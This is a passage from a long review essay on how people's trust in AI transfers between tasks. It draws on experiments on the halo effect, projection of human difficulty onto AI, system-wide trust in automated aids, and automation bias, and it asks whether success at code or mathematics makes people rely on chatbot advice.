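Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover of belief between tasks as irrational. That is right only if an assistant's accuracy at one task does not help predict its accuracy at another. Participants who used the same assistant throughout had little reason to assume this.

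Vafa and colleagues note that people can generalise in line with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, if they think an AI's performance on two questions is linked. In a mathematical model of this kind by Soh and colleagues, a person has expectations about every task at once, and a similarity score determines how far success at one task raises the expectation for another. The score is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for unrelated ones. It would be rational to disregard the AI's record on one task when judging it on another only if the score were 0.

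The simplest version has two tasks, A and B, whose accuracies vary equally from one assistant to another:

expected accuracy at B = average accuracy at B + ρ × (estimated accuracy at A − average accuracy at A).

Here ρ is the correlation between accuracy at task A and accuracy at task B across all the assistants a person might meet. If ρ is 0, the person should reset to expecting average accuracy at B. If ρ is 0.3, learning that an assistant is 10 points better than average at A should raise the expectation for B by 3 points, the carryover that Biswas and colleagues report. Someone who thinks that good assistants tend to be good at everything should carry over more.

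So even if the full 3 points were real, they would not show that people transfer too much trust. Whether they do depends on how closely abilities are correlated in real chatbots, which can't be measured with a scripted assistant.

People were more clearly at fault in how slowly they changed their minds within a task. Under Bayes' rule, each answer should move a person's belief by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t),

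where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the current belief, t is the number of answers so far including this one, and n₀ is how firmly the person held their starting belief. Someone who starts at 60% with n₀ equal to 9 should move up by 0.4/10, or 4 points, after one right answer. To estimate n₀, Biswas and colleagues asked each participant beforehand what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. Participants then moved only about half as far as the formula required, so the person in the example would reach 62% instead of 64%. They were slow by a standard that came from their own answers.

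This makes a misplaced belief last longer. A person who starts the grammar task expecting too much of the AI will give up that expectation slowly, even if the screen shows the correct answer after every round.

However, carryover seems to have only a small effect on what people do. In one of the regressions, a 10-point increase in belief in the assistant was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting it answer. A carryover of 3 points would therefore raise the odds by 5% or 6%, which would move someone from a 50% chance of letting it answer to about 51%.

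### What students trust ChatGPT to do

Outside the laboratory, people do distinguish between tasks. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated ChatGPT on average 3.05 for summarising, 3.01 for coding, 2.52 for problem-solving and 2.19 for finding sources.

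Bouyzourn and Birch's data give little evidence that students' trust in ChatGPT's code spreads to everything else. The correlation between trust in its code and overall trust was only 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero, though in a sample of this size the true figure could be as high as about 0.27. Trust in its sources correlated more strongly with overall trust, at 0.31. Computer science students, who presumably see more of its code, did not trust it significantly more overall than other students did. They did trust it more with proofreading and writing, which might be trust spreading from code to prose, or they might simply give it easier texts.

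One computer science undergraduate said debugging was safe to hand over because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". The same student would not use ChatGPT for anything important in life, which is close to the opposite of the second premise. If people trust code because they can test it, that reason does not apply to advice, however often the code works.

Other people may separate subjects less sharply. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), people relied on language models' statements 90.1% of the time in mathematics, 89.1% in philosophy and 83.3% in law. *Rel-A.I* suggests that people may still think of AI as a calculating machine. That would help explain the lower figure for law, but not why the figure for philosophy was only one point below that for mathematics.

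### From code to advice

None of these experiments tests whether seeing an AI succeed at mathematics or coding leads people to rely on its advice when they can't check it. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every round, and they leave both coding and unverifiable tasks to future work. Every question in Vafa and colleagues' survey had a correct answer, and anyone could see whether the robot had picked up the cup. No known experiment randomly varies what people see of an AI's success at mathematics or coding, then measures how far they rely on such advice.

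*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment found. In it, 270 Reddit users saw an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For about half of them, chosen at random, the assistant only summarised the post. For the rest, it also labelled the topics and checked the facts. People who saw all three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent, able, honest or concerned for their interests. The estimated effects on trust were all slightly positive, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Three ordinary functions are also much weaker evidence of ability than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be.

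In the same experiment, Mao and colleagues randomly varied two things that might make the assistant look more capable: the number of functions it had and whether it gave a short reason for its output. Neither had a reliable effect on trust, although people who thought the assistant more intelligent also trusted its ability, honesty and good intentions more. A survey without random assignment would have found only those correlations, and researchers might have concluded that an impression of intelligence improves people's other judgments of the assistant.

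Other research gives reasons to expect both more and less transfer. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people tended to see AI agents as a single, unified intelligence even when the evidence suggested otherwise. Such people might well take good code as a sign of good advice. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, in which case trust in an AI's code might not extend to its advice about a marriage.

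Biswas and colleagues' experiment could test whether skill at coding earns trust in advice with only two main changes. The first task would be coding, with people randomly assigned an assistant that fixes either 30% or 90% of the programs. The next task would be a personal dilemma with no correct answer to reveal. If the assistant's true accuracy had the same effect as in the original experiment, people given the more accurate assistant would have expectations of its advice about 5 points higher than the other group's.

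Trust might also move more easily from code to advice than from advice to code. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed science and logic questions with an AI that was either consistently right or consistently wrong. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable AI had no advantage, with students going along with it 38% of the time and with the unreliable one 48%. The experiment didn't test transfer, because all the questions were of one kind, but it suggests that a track record changes trust only when people can see it. A programmer sees a chatbot's record at code every day and could carry the resulting trust over to its advice on a marriage. If that advice is bad, they may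 never find out, and so would have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

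## The halo effect and the pull of hard problems

A programmer who trusts a chatbot's code might also trust its marriage advice without asking whether the two are connected. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which one good impression raises a person's ratings of unrelated qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying military ratings. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character.

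These correlations look too high, especially the one between intelligence and physique. But ratings alone can't show how closely the qualities themselves were correlated. Clever cadets may well have been better leaders, and some of the consistency in the judge's ratings may reflect the cadets' actual qualities.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem by using the same person to give different impressions. They showed 118 students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian lecturer who had a marked accent. In one version he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him and rated his looks, mannerisms and accent.

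Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, and a large majority of the cold group disliked it. He might have smiled more when playing the warm role, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both videos without sound to another 34 students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in each. Silent videos can't rule out a change in his accent, though, and 34 people would be too few to detect a small difference in his looks or mannerisms.

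Most of the students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version thought instead that his irritating features had made them dislike him. This is a problem for anyone who studies trust in AI by questionnaire, because users who sincerely say that a chatbot's coding has no bearing on how they judge its advice may be wrong.

### True halo, illusory halo and inference

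Psychologists call it true halo when two qualities receive similar ratings because they actually go together, and illusory halo when the rater creates or exaggerates the link. Suppose a user rates a chatbot highly for both code and advice. The similar ratings reflect true halo if systems that code well also tend to advise well and the user judged each separately. They reflect illusory halo if the user would have thought less of the same advice had the chatbot's code kept crashing.

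Both differ from reasoned inference, in which someone who has not yet seen any advice uses the quality of the code to predict the quality of the advice. The prediction is sound if it is no stronger than the real correlation between the two skills, and the user should rely on it less as they gather direct evidence about the advice. Nisbett and Wilson's students had direct evidence because they could see the lecturer's face, but their general impression of the lecturer still changed what they thought of it.

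Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to advice-taking because it tested judgments of a piece of work. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. Someone can likewise read all of a chatbot's advice, but if they can't tell whether it is good, they have little besides their impression of the chatbot to judge it by.

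### Judging an AI like a pupil

Halo experiments leave open which achievements impress people most. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI much as a teacher judges a pupil, and that difficult feats therefore carry extra weight. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The person assumes that the AI has a single level of ability, which affects how well it does on every task in a field.
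2. They assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI.
3. Success at a hard task then looks like proof of high ability, because weak pupils hardly ever manage it. Failure at an easy task looks like proof of low ability, because strong pupils hardly ever slip up there.
4. Having decided that the AI has high ability, they expect it to succeed at anything easier.

Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. They express the second step as

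perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 0 knows exactly what the AI finds hard, and someone with a λ of 1 goes entirely by what people find hard. Take a task that 2% of people fail and that an AI fails 40% of the time, such as counting the letters in a word. A person with a λ of 0.5 would expect it to be about as hard for the AI as a task with a 21% failure rate.

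The first step is a standard assumption in scoring school tests, and it works well for pupils. The second step causes the errors, because AI systems often fail at different tasks than people do.

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, and it missed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. Another 222 people then predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on some of these problems, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. They tried each problem before predicting, to get a sense of its difficulty, and earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

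When a problem was 10 points harder for people, the predicted chance of a correct answer fell by 6.6 points for a human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. The most optimistic tenth of those predicting a human's answers showed almost the same pattern, as if people pictured ChatGPT as a very good student.

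In the next part, people first estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated again. A success raised their estimate more when the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more when the problem was easy. Difficulty seemed to matter more after a success than after a failure. According to the regressions, the hardest successes raised belief by about 13 points more than the easiest, while the easiest failures lowered it by only about 5 points more than the hardest.

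This second part does not test the fourth step, in which seeing an AI succeed at a hard task makes people sure it will succeed at an easier one. People were only asked to predict performance on hard problems, because their confidence on easy ones was already too close to 100% to rise much. Dreyfuss and Raux also acknowledge that hard successes may have had a strong effect because hard problems resemble each other.

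### All or nothing

The delegation experiment comes closer to testing the fourth step. Dreyfuss and Raux first show mathematically that a manager with a λ of 1 can never settle on using an AI for only some tasks. If the AI does better than people at one task, the manager concludes that it has more ability than people and hands over the rest. If it does worse, the manager stops using it altogether.

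Participants then chose whether a person or an AI would solve problems of two kinds. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems, which were grade-school level, and 23% of the "green" ones, which were high-school level. The AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use people for blue and the AI for green. Participants made 60 practice choices, learning after each whether the human or AI they had picked got the answer right. Finally, they chose who would do ten problems of each colour.

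For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box", which the instructions described without using human terms for it. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group chose the best policy (55%, compared with 73%).

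Even after seeing 60 results, a third of the people who met Morgan still let the AI do easy problems that humans did better. This mistake lowered their scores by only about 1.2 correct answers out of 20 on average. The improvement in choosing the best policy is less certain than the drop in over-adoption. In an earlier round with 309 people, over-adoption fell but people were no better at choosing the best policy, apparently because many of them had misjudged which colour was harder for people. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the school levels clearly in the second round, and the improvement appeared.

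The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could by itself have discouraged them from handing everything over to it. But the difference in over-adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations. By the end of practice, the black-box group's beliefs about the AI's performance on easy and hard problems were uncorrelated, so people in that group had apparently stopped treating success at one kind as evidence about the other.

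### Odd answers to parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment on advice from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to the wrong question. Some of these failures look stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are both useless, but only the baby food advice is bizarre.

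The experiment involved 905 parents and expectant parents. Each saw five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. About half saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given after misreading the question, and the rest saw bizarre ones. A separate group of parents had already rated both kinds as equally useless.

Both kinds of failure lowered trust, but trust fell 75% more after the bizarre answers, and estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen bizarre answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used the chatbot. These numbers are small, so the result for actual use is fragile.

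The bizarre answers reduced trust, but nearly two in five parents still wanted the link. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the extra loss of trust misplaced because Dewey is accurate overall and a bizarre mismatch is weak evidence of the quality of its other answers. But the parents had no way of knowing how Dewey worked, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system may do best to start by judging it as they would a person.

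Worryingly, the chatbot lost less trust for a useless answer that sounded reasonable than for an equally useless one that didn't. Parents could at least see that an answer about installing a car seat did not recommend a brand. A modern chatbot's bad advice about a marriage will usually be on topic and well written, so people may not trust the chatbot any less.

### A gold medal and a silly mistake

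The same reasoning shows how a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could affect trust in advice. Suppose someone believes that AI systems are either strong or weak, with equal chances, and guesses how each kind would perform by thinking about people. The numbers here are invented:

| Task | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Wins an olympiad gold | 60% | 1% |
| Gives sound everyday advice | 95% | 60% |
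| Counts the letters in a word correctly | 99.9% | 80% |

Before hearing any news about the system, this person expects its advice to be sound 77.5% of the time. Then the system wins an olympiad gold medal, which a strong system is 60 times as likely to do as a weak one. The person is now 98% sure that the system is strong and expects sound advice about 94% of the time. Everyday advice seems far easier than an olympiad problem, since friends give it to each other constantly, so the medal appears to be enough reason to trust the system's advice.

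Next the system miscounts the letters in "strawberry", as ChatGPT once did. This person thinks a weak system is 200 times as likely as a strong one to make that mistake, so their confidence that the system is strong falls to 23%. They now expect sound advice 68% of the time, less than before the medal. Failing the sixth olympiad problem, as both companies' models did in 2025, would have barely lowered their confidence, because nearly everyone fails problems like that.

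Both swings depend on the figures in the table. The mistake would have no effect if the person learned that strong systems miscount letters as often as weak ones do, and the medal would have none if they thought both kinds gave equally sound advice.

The second of these is the most doubtful part of the argument from mathematics to advice. Dreyfuss and Raux tested projection within school mathematics and, separately, within parenting advice, but never from one to the other. They suggest that people see mathematical ability as closer to ability in physics than in literature, which would fit Vafa and colleagues' finding that people link only some subjects. Judging an AI like a person might protect against the error, since few people would ask someone for marriage advice just because that person had won a mathematics medal.

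### Competence, warmth and a human manner

Two experiments from 2026 looked for spillover in how people judge chatbots. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people, mostly of student age, hold more than 2,000 exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each person discussed one topic, which was biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice. They rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second exchange. Raising each quality from minimal to maximal had these effects, in points:

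| Rating | More competence | More warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Warmth | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| Human-likeness | No reliable effect | +1.3 |

Competence had by far the larger effect on trust, and nearly all of that effect came from raising it from minimal to medium. Competence also made the chatbot seem warmer, by twice as much as warmth made it seem more competent. That looks like a halo effect, with people mistaking skill for kindness. However, a chatbot instructed to be incompetent may write muddled replies that really are less friendly, and Kadambi and colleagues had no equivalent of the silent video to check for this. Their experiment also tested competence within a conversation, so it can't show whether skill at biology would have led people to trust the chatbot about relationships.

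People trusted the chatbot about as much on personal topics as on factual ones. With only about 29 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the finding doesn't support the hope that people automatically become more wary when a question is about their own lives.

Cues about what an assistant can do had less effect in Mao and colleagues' experiment with Reddit users. Participants rated the three-function assistant as slightly more intelligent than the one-function version, but the study made twelve comparisons, and a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.04 before correction and 0.17 after). Participants who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge noticed the extra functions more, so such cues may work best on people who already know the technology. Mao and colleagues found this exploratory result by searching ten possible relationships.

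Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like believed more strongly that it had their interests at heart but did not think it more able. All these ratings came from a single questionnaire, so a general good impression could have produced the link. The Morgan experiment is better evidence that a human manner affects decisions, because Dreyfuss and Raux assigned that manner at random and measured what people chose.

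None of the assistant's three functions in Mao and colleagues' study is hard for a person, so their weak result does not contradict the claim that hard problems impress people. By Dreyfuss and Raux's reasoning, success at such tasks should reveal little about ability.

### Old models and present users

Several of these findings involve systems that are now obsolete. ChatGPT 3.5 missed nearly a fifth of the school problems, and Gemini 2.0 is several generations old. The delegation experiment depended on an AI that was worse than people at grade-school mathematics, but today anyone would be right to hand every such problem to a leading model.

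The claim about human inference depends less on the models, because the experiments measured what people believed. People can assume of any AI system that it finds hard what humans find hard, and Nisbett and Wilson found the halo effect in a study that didn't involve computers. The assumption will mislead people wherever an AI's weak spots still differ from their own. However, λ may have changed, because people who have used chatbots for three more years have had time to learn that a system can solve a famous problem and still get a simple one wrong. No one has repeated the belief experiment to find out whether they have learned this.

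Dreyfuss and Raux also work out how projection would affect people's use of AI as it improves. At first people avoid AI for too long, because its silly mistakes make it look weak even at tasks it does well. Once its overall record passes a certain point, they switch to using it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. If that is right, overtrust should begin in the years when AI stops making obvious mistakes.

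## When several automated aids are trusted as one

A chatbot that fixes code and advises on marriages is one product with many functions. Psychologists have studied similar cases since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated factories and aircraft where one operator supervises several automated aids. An operator with component-specific trust judges each aid on its own record, so a faulty fuel gauge doesn't affect their trust in the autopilot. An operator with system-wide trust judges all the aids as a single unit, so the faulty gauge makes them doubt the autopilot too.

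A user with system-wide trust in a chatbot would trust its advice as much as its code. Experiments show that people often treat several aids as one, but nearly all of these experiments show distrust spreading from a faulty aid to reliable ones. The worry about chatbots is that trust in their code will spread to their advice, and there is much less evidence that trust spreads.

### From a simulated plant to eight gauges

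In the earliest experiments, people's trust was component-specific. Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that people's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

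Later experiments with aircraft gauges found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges during a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, with differing reliability. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, give the reliability levels as 100%, 85% and 75%. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one figure for the whole system rather than judging each aid separately.

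In a system with two aids, a faulty one is half the system, so researchers added more. In 2010, Rice and Geels used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one, and removed the tracking task. People still treated the aids as one. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid was still largely consistent with system-wide trust.

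In 2013, Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight, with one aid either perfect or 70% reliable, and people still treated all eight as one. False alarms had a stronger effect than missed faults. Bad advice about a marriage is more like a missed fault, because nothing prompts the person to notice it.

Rice and colleagues then tested whether reading about a failure would have the same effect. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and in the other nothing went wrong. Participants rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat screens from −3 to +3. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some read that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. They rated their trust in the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock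 brakes.

People who read about a failure gave lower ratings in both scenarios, and Rice and colleagues report that the loss spread to the devices that had worked. But their main statistical tests pool all five devices, so they don't show how much trust the four working ones lost. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the working devices. Age, gender and income did not predict this loss, but with about 50 people in one failure group and 60 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

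Some of the lost trust may have been reasonable. Oxygen masks that drop by mistake could mean the airline skimps on maintenance, and the same mechanics may look after the flaps.

### What averaging implies

Suppose one aid is 100% reliable and another is 70% reliable, and a person treats both as 85% reliable. They undertrust the perfect aid by 15 points and overtrust the other by 15. The harm depends on how cautious they are. Someone who double-checks any aid they consider less than 80% reliable will check neither, so 30% of the worse aid's answers will mislead them. Someone who double-checks any aid they consider less than 90% reliable will check both and waste effort on the perfect one.

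Adding more good aids makes overtrust in the bad one the larger error. With seven perfect aids and one that is 70% reliable, the average reliability is about 96%. A person who trusts all eight equally, at that average, will undertrust each perfect aid by about 4 points and overtrust the faulty one by about 26. Researchers have mostly emphasised the loss of trust in good aids rather than the excess trust in the bad one.

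People probably average only in part, since Lopez and colleagues describe the reliable aids as losing less trust than the unreliable one. A simple way to express this is

trust in an aid = (1 − k) × its own reliability + k × average reliability of all the aids,

where k is 0 for component-specific trust and 1 for complete system-wide trust. If k is 0.4, the person treats the perfect aid as 94% reliable and the other as 76%.

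This assumes that people can see how each aid performs, which chatbot users often can't do for advice. Suppose a chatbot's code works 95% of the time and its advice is sound 60% of the time. A user who sees results only for the code, and pools everything, will treat the advice as 95% reliable too. So pooling, which makes operators undertrust a good gauge, could make chatbot users overtrust bad advice. This follows from the theory, but the gauge experiments didn't test it.

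### Whether trust spreads as easily as distrust

The most direct evidence that trust spreads between devices comes from Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*. They showed 600 people recruited online in Japan a computer-animated video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Before and after the video, participants rated their trust in a different device, either a self-driving truck that would also park or a drone that would carry luggage through a city. Trust in the second device rose, although participants had not yet seen it perform its task. One participant expected the drone to work well "because the parking was smooth".

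Okuoka and colleagues had no group that rated the second device twice without watching the car, so some of the rise in trust may reflect people getting used to the task and the questions. Trust also rose as much for the drone as for the truck, as one would expect if the car's success had little effect. In Soh and colleagues' robot experiment, by contrast, similarity between tasks mattered a great deal.

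Another part of the experiment is more convincing because it compares randomly assigned groups. Some participants saw a cartoon agent operate the car and then move to the second device. Others saw a different agent on each device, with its own name, colour and voice. General trust in the second device rose more when the car's agent moved to it than when the device had its own agent. But the groups did not differ reliably in how much more they expected the device to succeed at its task. Okuoka and colleagues also did not check whether participants realised that the devices were different.

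Distrust of an AI seems to spread more easily than trust. Duan et al. found this both within and between teams when they paired teams, each with two people and an AI teammate, on simulated reconnaissance missions with remotely piloted aircraft. Word of mouth was especially important between teams, where people had less direct experience of the other team's AI. The study had only 40 participants, or ten pairs of teams, so the result needs repeating.

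If chatbots work the same way, code that crashes would lower trust in advice more than working code would raise it. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that wrong answers change people's beliefs about other questions more often than right answers do. Trust in advice could still rise among people who see many successes and few failures, as users of the best coding models increasingly do.

### When people keep the aids apart

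Experienced operators may be better at judging each aid separately. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator for six missions. On each mission, the pilot monitored four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone.

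The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Whether the drones had different kinds of names and apparent capabilities also made no clear difference. But the experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could have missed a moderate loss of trust, and Lyons warned against relying on one small study.

Jackson's master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), again found system-wide trust in a similar setting. Participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone made participants trust and use the other one less, even though the other was perfectly reliable.

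Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why results differ. Most experiments use students who spend less than an hour with the system, whereas Lee and Moray's participants returned over several days. Many experiments also impose time pressure or a second task, so people may have to rely on all the automation or none of it. Chatbot users often have months of experience and can take their time, which should help them judge each function separately, at least where they can see the results.

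### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would judge functions separately if each had its own voice. They had 82 students use a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms. Half used one voice assistant for the whole house, and the other half used a different named assistant for each room. Both groups could also set the lights by hand.

The app worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it failed in the living room 40% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. Students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100 after each stage:

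| Room | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, only the change in the living room was statistically reliable. With one voice, trust changed in every room, but it rose in the three rooms that still worked. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room affected judgments of the others. Averaging would have lowered trust in all four rooms, so it doesn't explain the result. The living room's failures may have made the other rooms look good by contrast. Students may also have trusted an assistant's reports of success more after hearing it admit failure.

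The number of voices did not reliably affect how often students used the automation, though the averages moved in the same direction as trust. With one voice, use of the three working rooms rose from about 34% of trials to 51%, while with four voices it barely changed. The experiment may have been too small to establish that difference.

Most chatbots answer under one name on every subject, much as the single assistant did in every room. The experiment suggests that a shared identity can make people's trust in one function depend on how well another performs, and that separate personas might weaken that dependence. It doesn't show that good code raises trust in advice, because the assistant did the same simple job in all four rooms and students heard about every mistake. If the result applied directly to chatbots, a bug in the code might even raise trust in the advice by making the advice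 look better in comparison.

Automated aids may also need to differ in more than appearance for people to treat them as separate. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which people supervised four drones. People still treated the drones as one system even though each had a different colour, size and wing shape.

### From one algorithm to all of them

Distrust can spread even between systems that different organisations run. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people, on how people react to mistakes by AI in government. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person, in Kentucky, was to miscalculate benefits. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm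 and 4.84 for the person.

The gap was similar in a sample of people with a background in computing or technology. In another experiment, people's scores on a 16-question test about AI did not affect the gap. Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as much more alike than humans are, so they treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the rest. When participants were told that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap nearly disappeared (4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person). It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

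These experiments compared an algorithm's failure with a person's failure but had no condition without a failure. Part of the gap could therefore come from an existing belief that algorithms handle benefits badly. The experiment with different contractors counts against that explanation, although telling people that the algorithms have little in common nearly tells them what to conclude.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied the same kind of spillover across several tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, it found that people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly. Distrust can also spread after a moral failure. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to all AI systems, more than they did from one human to other humans.

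If people think AI systems are all alike, one system's success might also raise trust in the others. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from an unreleased model, could then raise trust in the chatbot on someone's phone. Longoni and colleagues tested only failures, and Duan et al.'s result suggests that a success would have less effect than a failure.

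## Automation bias and reliance without feedback

People can rely too much on an automated aid even if they haven't seen it succeed at anything else. Psychologists call this automation bias when someone uses an automated recommendation in place of their own search and judgment, and so fails to catch its errors. In an omission error, the aid fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence that they have or could easily get.

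Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with leaving their spouse. If it doesn't mention pensions and they never think to ask, that is an omission error. If it tells them that moving out won't affect their claim to the house, and they move out without opening a letter from their solicitor warning against it, that is a commission error.

The third premise is that people rely on advice without finding out when it is wrong. For that to be true, people must follow advice even when it is wrong, and they must keep following it because they get no feedback.

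### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half the students had a computer aid that told them which button to press and when. The aid gave no instruction for six of the events, and six times it gave one that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

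Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Overtrust doesn't explain these errors, because students underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed it over instruments they knew to be right. They also hadn't seen it do well at another task. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

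The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The joystick took most of their attention, so it was reasonable to follow an aid that was usually right, even though this sometimes went badly wrong. Taking a chatbot's advice on everything could be reasonable in the same way and carry the same risk.

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for that attention. Both affect experts as well as novices, and later work has found automation bias in clinicians.

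Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A second experiment in Skitka's report partly contradicts this. Explaining omission and commission errors to students beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. Adding a co-pilot or telling students to verify every instruction did not reliably reduce errors.

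A student in the simulator could have caught each error by glancing at a gauge. The experiment therefore shows that people skip easy checks, but not what they do when they have no way to check, as when someone asks an AI for advice about a failing marriage.

### When people turn against a machine

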